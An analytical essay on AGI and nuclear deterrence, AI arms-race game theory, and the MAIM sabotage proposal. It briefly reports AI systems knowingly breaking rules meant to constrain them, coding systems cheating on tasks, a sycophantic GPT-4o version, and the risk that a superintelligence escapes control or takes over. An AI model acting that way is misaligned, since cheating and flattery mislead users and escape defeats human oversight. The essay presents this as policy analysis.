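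He first points to the complexity of an attack, which would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned, and replacing the people with machines would add hardware and software that could fail.

A state could not rehearse a disarming strike on the real target and correct what failed, so planners would have to rely on simulations built on assumptions about the enemy. AGI might improve those simulations, but planners would find it very hard to tell whether it had. Winter-Levy sees the same problem with cyberattacks, because testing malware on a rival's command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

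The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, often cheaply, by building decoys, hanging netting over roads or driving its launchers faster. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice, because the information it would need does not exist until the toss. The defender also knows its own forces better than an attacker does, and can practise against simulated attacks.

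Finally, a state that no longer trusted its existing nuclear forces could deliver its weapons in other ways or base them elsewhere. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate government might smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

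### How reliable would a strike have to be?

The more steps a disarming strike requires, the more reliable each step must be. As a rough illustration, suppose a strike has 200 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each is 99.9% reliable, the chance is about 82%.

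So, as Fearon says, a plan made of very reliable parts can still be likely to fail. But by the same calculation, an AI system that could cut the failure rate tenfold would make the same plan likely to succeed, so complexity alone is weaker protection than it first appears.

The assumption of independence leaves out at least two things. First, an attacker can build in backups. If each step has a 99% chance of working and gets a second, independent try, the strike succeeds about 98% of the time. Second, failures can share a cause. If one bad assumption about Chinese decoys makes every attack on a mobile launcher fail, the backups fail too. Shared causes can make a flawless strike more likely than the simple calculation implies, because the failures are concentrated in fewer scenarios. But when the strike fails, a large part of the arsenal may survive.

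More important, nobody would know the true reliability. A planner who thought 99% and 99.9% equally likely would estimate the chance of success at about 48%. Fearon's point about testing is therefore stronger than his point about complexity. AI can improve individual parts without giving anyone a trustworthy estimate of how the whole system would perform against an enemy trying to make it fail.

The calculation counts anything short of perfection as failure, which may be too strict. A leader who expected waiting to bring ruin might accept the loss of a city. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to destroy one could mean losing far more than a city.

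### Can a computer put the clues together?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may be unable to find a hidden arsenal no matter how good its sensors and chips become. One reason, according to Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is that intelligence may be wrong or deliberately false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of the enemy's deceptions, but any data supporting that theory could also be false.

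The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Fusing sensor data means finding the arrangement of real objects that best explains all the readings. If sensors pick up 40 possible launchers and each could be real or a decoy, there are about a trillion combinations. With 100 possible launchers, there are more than a million trillion trillion. A computer can't judge each launcher separately because the readings are linked. One truck may account for several readings, and it cannot be in two places at once. Extra data rules out some combinations but also adds to the work, and Geist argues that the work can grow faster than any realistic supply of computing power, in which case the answer would come too late to use in a strike.

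Lin admires this argument but sees two limits. It applies to the worst case, and practical cases may be easier. Approximate answers can also take much less computing. Simplified models of protein folding are also intractable in the worst case, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many real proteins well.

Unlike a protein, though, a nuclear power can use decoys and would try to make the attacker solve the hard cases. An approximate answer is also less useful when missing a single submarine can ruin the plan. Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt promises of perfect knowledge of an enemy's forces, but it cannot show that every real arsenal will stay hidden.

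### The evidence on submarines

Estimates of how long submarines will stay hidden differ. An Australian National University study, described in the university's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), found that submarines' advantages are "likely to evaporate" over about thirty years. According to an article from City St George's, a London university, by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies.

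Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in this debate, including quantum and space-based sensors, and reached the opposite conclusion. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improves detection, and the improvement is incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

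Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He proposes finding submarines with large constellations of satellites. Some would use radar to detect wakes, and others would use lasers that might find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Drones cannot yet operate independently for long enough, but he expects AI-assisted research to improve them substantially.

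It is hard to be certain here, but Sanchez's finding is better evidence about existing sensors, while Pimpale's case depends on building a great deal of new equipment cheaply. Geography also matters, as Russian and Chinese submarines generally patrol closer to home. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same sensors and drones can protect or threaten missile submarines. According to Asia Times, China's growing undersea sensor network already poses a problem for American submarines in the South China Sea.

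History suggests the danger may come and go. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. According to Winter-Levy, this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but Soviet planners were slow to adapt.

### Missile defence and the cost of an interceptor

The United States is already trying to build a much larger missile shield, called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes space-based interceptors as the shield's most contentious element. These satellites would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. Companies are competing to build the constellation, which does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). The first large tests concentrated on software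 and command links (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). According to *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the shield's aim is narrower than stopping a full Russian attack.

Winter-Levy writes that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years. Large attacks are much harder to stop because interceptors must deal with many warheads and decoys in under half an hour.

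A missile defence might still stop the warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose 15 survive and the defence stops each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that none gets through is only about 21%. If the probability is 99%, that chance rises to about 86%. Both figures again assume that the interceptions are independent, which would not be true if the warheads were accompanied by a new kind of decoy.

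Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept missile shields impractical. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

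His own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would not be enough. It would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but decoys are much cheaper than missiles, so in his example the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold.

Even the tenfold cut looks demanding. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production, which includes materials, welding and launch operations. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that many bought-in parts are expensive because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost a few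 thousand. Still, his forecast depends on AI transforming manufacturing as well as research and administration.

His argument does expose a weakness in Fearon's. Fearon assumes that a defender can keep adding decoys, submarines and launchers, but a state far behind in AI might bankrupt itself doing so.

### Fearon's case and the AI of 2026

AI has improved a great deal since Fearon published his chapter in September 2025. In June 2026, Pimpale credited OpenAI with discoveries in mathematics and physics. It would now be unwise to base an argument on AI being too weak to solve hard scientific problems.

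Fearon's argument does not rest on that. He expected AI to do very well on well-defined problems, and extended his claims to systems far beyond human ability. A computer can check every line of a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail, but a state has no equivalent way to check a disarming strike before launching it. Such discoveries do suggest that AI could rapidly improve the parts of a strike that engineers can test, such as sonar processing, satellite design and missile guidance.

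Hacking is a more serious challenge to his case. Pimpale points to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that has discovered software vulnerabilities. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear command systems more rigorously from other networks and protecting radio links with encryption and printed code tables. Disconnection is not a complete defence, because the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the plant's control systems were not on the internet.

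Even Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, and worries more that AI could confuse or delay them. Defenders will use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A cyberattack would probably disrupt command networks only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender recovered.

Fearon's conclusion still looks right for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied arsenals. China's arsenal is smaller and Britain's depends entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough against one kind of weapon would weaken their deterrents more. Fearon is more confident than his evidence justifies that AGI "will not lead to repeal" of the nuclear revolution, because nobody can list the methods that superintelligence might invent.

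### Keeping a deterrent at greater risk

A rival could keep its deterrent by taking measures that discourage a surprise attack but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider automatic retaliation systems, or letting more people order a launch so that assassins could not prevent retaliation by killing the president. A weaker state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter an attacker whose shield could stop every missile.

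Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a secure second strike could bring new dangers. He also thinks a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first is more likely to make a crisis more dangerous, through the mutual fear Schelling described, than to tempt a leader into a planned attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that secure forces help here because states that trust their second strike seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

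A leading state could also gain a lot without disarming a rival. Nuclear threats are not credible over minor interests, and Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win more proxy wars. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere.

### A gradual transition or a sudden gap?

The defender's countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly one state could pull ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects no single decisive moment. He argues that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and reach some fields well before others. Scientists will have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make the products, which may take years. He also expects several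 technical approaches to contribute, so that no state leads in everything at once. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also rejects scenarios of a very fast takeoff.

Other writers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which then makes further improvements even faster. AI already speeds up AI research, and a strong version of this process could turn a short lead into a very large one. If one state is a year ahead when its AI starts doing research ten times as fast, it will have made ten years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time its rival reaches the same point. Lalwani, who doubts that AI will break deterrence, concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

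Recent progress gives mixed support to Mazarr's prediction that AI's abilities will be uneven across fields. Pimpale finds that these abilities have grown at roughly the same rate across various fields, which counts against very uneven gains. But he also describes AI as fairly mature in software development and much less advanced in electrical and mechanical engineering, which fits the prediction.

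A sudden lead in AI would also take time to become a military lead. Satellites, drones and interceptors require factories and launches, and a rival would see many of the launches. Cyberattack needs the least construction, so it could come soonest, but its effects are also the most temporary. The worst case for deterrence is probably that the leading state makes its breakthrough in secret and then automates production before its rival understands what has happened. Mazarr grants that even a false belief that a decisive moment is approaching could lead to violence.

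Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt about the intelligence explosion. A decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI. Very fast development leaves less time for safety work, which makes loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no state would have the advantage.

### Would a lead last?

A single improvement in AI may not be enough to give a state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to keep a large lead long enough to use it, even as rivals tried to copy its models.

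Developers can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that developers have done this to competitors through ordinary customer access. They also cite Brundage and Werner's argument that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. On that view, a lead would tend to shrink. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the possibility that it might grow if AI systems kept finding more efficient ways to train their successors.

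Distillation works only if the copier can use the stronger model. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would probably keep its best systems secret, as AI companies already do with some of theirs. Copying from public models is therefore weak evidence that a secret lead would disappear.

A rival could still steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that stole the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would immediately have nearly the same system, but would need enough advanced chips to run many copies and the skill to improve it.

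A rival can maintain deterrence without fully catching up in AI if it keeps enough of its weapons hidden or protected. Some ways to do this, such as using decoys and netting, require no advanced AI. A stolen or distilled model could help the rival design better methods and find flaws in its own command systems, if it got the model early enough to act on the results.

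## Is the competition for AGI an arms race, and is racing rational?

American officials often describe the competition with China over AI as a race. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Critics doubt that the competition is an arms race. Even if it is, racing may not be in either country's interest.

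### The arms-race label

The main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop mostly to sell products. If AI makes Chinese hospitals or American factories more productive, that does not directly make the other country less safe.

A race also needs a finish line, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no such thing as a GDP race. They say a state is racing to AGI only if its main aim in frontier AI is to get there first, because it believes the winner could dominate the losers. In 2025 they saw little sign of this. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights for anyone to download.

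More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reached much the same view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports, and has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and a commercial interest in competitive policies.

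This is fairly good evidence about public policy, but weaker evidence about what either government would do if superintelligence seemed close. Relaxed export rules may also reflect pressure from chip makers more than any view about a race.

Calling the competition for AGI an arms race can help to create one. If American officials speed up because they expect China to race, Chinese officials have a new reason to speed up too. The British officers who planned the Seistan railway made a similar mistake by never considering that neither side might build a railway.

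The competition could still behave like an arms race in two ways. The first is military AI. Armed forces buy drones, cyberweapons and targeting systems with their rivals in mind. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that a technology with both civilian and military uses encourages worst-case assumptions about a rival's progress and intentions. Sarah Kreps adds in another chapter that there is no equivalent of missiles to count, because much of the progress is in private code, data and computing clusters.

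The second is a contest for superintelligence. If governments believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage, the contest has a finish line, whether or not they are right. It would matter little that companies were building it, particularly if governments paid for data centres and helped guard them, as Brundage expects.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. The term "arms race" therefore doesn't fit commercial competition in AI well, though it would fit a state-backed contest for superintelligence.

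### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who say a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, their name for Jervis's stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

The difference can depend on a single number. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are invented for illustration. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

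| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 10 on success, −10 on disaster | 1 |

If there is no chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets a payoff of 10 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

Let *d* be the chance that a lone racer causes a disaster, such as losing control of its AI. Racing alone is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 10 − 20*d*. Once *d* exceeds 30%, racing alone is worth less than the 4 that each side gets from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a trust dilemma.

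If the chance of disaster is 35%, racing alone is worth 3. If the rival holds back with probability *r*, restraint is worth 4*r* and racing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), so restraint is better when *r* is above 50%. If the chance of disaster is 50%, racing alone is worth 0, and restraint is better when *r* is above 20%. The more dangerous the race looks, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

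*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the point at which the game changes. Measuring gains and losses from mutual restraint, the critical chance of disaster is

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from disaster).

In the table, winning is 6 points better than mutual restraint and disaster is 14 points worse, so trying to win is worse than mutual restraint if the chance of disaster is above 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. That threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

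Their estimates don't settle whether racing is rational, because the formula also depends on how much a leader wants to win. One reader replied that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, which would raise the critical chance to 50%. People in power might think this way if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

The chance of disaster is also very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, which makes a very low estimate harder to defend. But they also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Two well-informed governments could easily disagree about whether the chance of disaster exceeds a threshold of 10% or 30%.

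### RAND's models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND formally model a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The first country receives a payoff of *A* and the second receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

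The result depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), exceeds the shared cost, *c*. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The expected gain is a quarter of 80, or 20. If *c* is 15, accelerating is the best choice whatever the other country does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

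In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to create the full danger. If the rival is already accelerating, a country that joins in improves its chance of winning and adds no danger.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the risk, which could change whether matching a rival is worthwhile. Suppose the first country to accelerate causes a loss of 30 and the second adds another 25. Matching a reckless rival would then bring an expected gain of 20 but an additional loss of 25, so a country would do better keeping to the baseline pace even if its rival did not. A state deciding whether to join a race therefore needs to consider how much danger its own programme would add, as well as how dangerous AGI is overall.

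In the model, both countries also see the same risks. If they don't, one government that takes the danger lightly is enough to start a race the other would rather avoid. For example, if Washington put the danger at 15 and Beijing put it at 30, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did, and Beijing, expecting this, would accelerate too.

In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If they knew which round would be the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But if they don't know when AGI will arrive, each can promise to keep to the baseline pace unless the other accelerates, and threaten to accelerate permanently if it does. Whether this threat works depends partly on what each country gains in the rounds before AGI arrives.

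Suppose the cost is 15, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. In each round without AGI, a country earns 2 if both keep to the baseline, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it alone accelerates. Each country would accelerate if it had to choose one pace for good, but if the countries can respond to each other, they can sustain cooperation unless the chance that AGI arrives in the next round exceeds about 74%. Above that, the game would probably end before one country could punish the other for cheating.

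On these assumptions, countries can agree on restraint more easily while AGI still seems some way off. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The first of several models is a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from breakthroughs in AGI, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

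The two RAND studies therefore differ on repeated play, which can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. Both results are possible because repeated play lets rivals reward restraint but also lets them keep harming each other, and game theory does not guarantee which they will do.

The studies agree more closely on what could make cooperation possible. In both, shared danger gives the countries a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on goodwill. When Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, the two countries may find it worthwhile to cooperate on nonproliferation.

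### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence seem necessary also make it self-defeating. The case for racing requires that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. If both are true, a state that races faces three dangers.

The first is war, because a nuclear power that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to interfere. The racing state could avoid interference if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be little need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very difficult at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a close race with no time to spare for safety. Espionage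 makes the problem worse, because a rival that can steal the research erases the lead, while one that cannot is more tempted to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the world's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman also think the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make escape more likely.

The third danger is concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

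They conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In their illustrative game, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With those values, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. They infer that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

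That low threshold comes mainly from the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. The three dangers support a low value, but how low depends on who is deciding. A small group that expected to control the system might see concentrated power as a benefit. A government confident in its safety methods could accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still believe that its own project was quite safe.

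Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a government would race. Suppose American leaders think that if they race to build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If they regard these outcomes as equally bad, they will race and accept the 10% risk.

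Either of two changes could reverse this choice. American leaders could come to regard human extinction as more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, which would be enough if China would keep control of its system. Or they could find that China would probably hold back if the United States did, which would reduce the 20%.

### What follows if winning is worth less?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing is against a state's own interest, but their argument does not assume that superintelligence would be decisive. They first model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to account for the risks, which makes the race more harmful but leaves the dilemma intact. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone to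 3, because a lead in AGI may not allow the winner to dominate.

On these numbers, a state now has nothing to lose by racing. It gets as much as it would by holding back if its rival also holds back, and more if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, and their argument also relies on using deterrence and cooperation to make a rival less likely to race.

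Applying the risks to a lone racer as well could strengthen the table, since that racer may also lose control of its AI. If this reduced the value of racing alone to 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back. Doubts about a decisive advantage make racing less attractive, but in this game holding back can be the better choice only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

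An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion, that ignoring the risk of extinction from AGI is the rational choice because everyone would share that risk but only the winner would enjoy supremacy. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The article argues that nobody would sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might accept the same odds for a chance at world supremacy.

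The last step is mistaken because a state that shares a disaster with the rest of the world still suffers it. In the example above, a 50% chance of disaster makes racing alone worth nothing, compared with 4 for mutual restraint. A state can leave the danger out of its decision only if its own choice would not change that danger, perhaps because the rival is certain to build an equally unsafe system anyway. The article's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will race, which the value of the prize does not prove.

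### Safety under competition

All these arguments rely on the assumption that competition makes AI more dangerous. Brundage gives some evidence for this from AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers usually had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

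Brundage doubts that testing got shorter because companies had become better at it. If they had, he argues, fewer known or easily discovered faults should have reached the public. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too readily, and widely available coding systems sometimes cheated on the problems they were given.

These examples make it quite plausible that companies cut corners under pressure, though they don't show how much of the problem competition caused. Most of them involve American companies competing for customers. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that pressure unless it also led to rules for the companies. But governments that believed their survival was at stake might put much more pressure on developers than customers do.

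Speed also reduces the time available for safety research. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a race that doubles the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that technical work cannot deal with every danger. It might keep an AI system obedient without preventing its owner from misusing it or a rival from starting a war. Those problems require laws and agreements, which take time.

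Kreps disagrees that slower progress is safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may misjudge them. Faster progress could shorten that period if the main governments and companies could observe the progress, and AGI itself might help leaders predict how a crisis would develop.

She argues for speed with moderate openness, but a race would make openness harder. She acknowledges this, noting that a state that shared information while its rival kept secrets could be at a disadvantage. Her case is therefore more persuasive for visible commercial progress than for a contest between two secret state projects.

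### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might abolish free elections, monitor everyone, and make its rule permanent. People who want the United States to race need only believe that a democracy would be less likely to use such power in this way, even if its leaders are flawed.

This fear does not by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because the critical chance of disaster depends on the value of winning and the harm from disaster, not on how bad losing would be. But fear of losing does mean that restraint requires more trust. In the earlier example, with a 35% chance of disaster, suppose that restraining alone is worth −10 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if the rival is more than about 92% likely to hold back, up from 50%. If the value of mutual racing also falls, from 1 to −4,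 because the rival might win that race too, the threshold is still about 86%.

A government could therefore believe that a race was very dangerous, prefer mutual restraint, and still decide to race because it was only 80% sure that its rival would hold back. I think this is the strongest form of the case for racing, since it accepts most of what the critics say about the risks.

Supporters of racing also argue that a lead can be used to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend more time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Researchers may also need very capable models, to study and to use as assistants, before they can learn how to control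 them. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States wins, China refrains from attacking as it falls behind, and Washington then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use the lead that way. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. Models that help with safety research are most useful to a developer that has time to use them.

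A lead could still be valuable to a government that had committed in advance to using the extra time for safety work. But a government racing because it fears falling behind will be reluctant to give up its lead, especially if it does not know exactly how large the lead is.

If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, most of these arguments for restraint would be much weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race in that case. They think it is unrealistic, because no government is certain to race and each one's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. An American decision to race would make a Chinese one more likely, so American officials cannot treat the chance that China will hold back as fixed.

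## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and how is it meant to work?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for deterring rival states from racing to superintelligence, even if they do not trust each other. Each state would expect the others to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, so a bid would not be worth making. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

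Schmidt gives the example of a rival about six months behind the United States. In most contests, a gap like that could leave a fairly stable balance. But if progress becomes fast enough once AI reaches some level of ability, the rival may never catch up. According to Fortune (2025), Schmidt thinks the rival would then have to consider bombing American data centres.

### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

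1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A rival in control could use it to dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control would put every country in danger.
2. States that understand this will not wait to see which happens.
3. They have the means to act, because AI projects are easy to disrupt.
4. A bid for dominance therefore invites sabotage.
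5. Expecting sabotage, no state dares to make one.

Someone who shares Fearon's doubts that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent can still accept the first step, because they may think that a system nobody controls would endanger every country. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even a state's allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control. But a government that feared only a loss of control would have the same reason to stop its own project, which would make a mutual halt easier to negotiate.

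On the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no American assurance of peaceful intentions would satisfy Russia. On the third, they point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into AI research.

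The possible actions range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. In a desperate situation, a state might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because milder methods would be enough.

In Snyder's terms, this is mainly deterrence by denial, since the sabotage makes the bid for superintelligence fail. Its advantage over nuclear retaliation is that a state still has a reason to act after the threat has failed to deter its rival. Sabotage removes the danger the state feared, at least for a while, whereas destroying an enemy's cities may gain it nothing once its own are lost. Critics doubt, however, that a state would accept the risk of war.

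The threat of sabotage works better against a state that has something to gain by complying, which is Schelling's point about the promise a threat must carry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bid is worth 100, the project costs 20, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. If the state could get 30 by developing AI more cautiously, a bid makes sense only if the chance of successful sabotage is below 50%. If protecting the project raises its cost to 40, that threshold falls to 30%, so protection is worthwhile only if it makes sabotage much less likely. If caution is worth nothing to the state and the project still costs 20, sabotage has to be more than 80% likely to deter it.

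### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a standoff could be stable if states took measures to maintain it. One measure is to clarify the escalation ladder, the sequence of increasingly severe steps a state might take against a threatening project. If both sides understand the lower steps in advance, the victim of a limited cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. The lower steps also have to work. In a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says the United States should improve its espionage and its ability to disable data centres by cyberattack, so that it would not have to turn to missiles.

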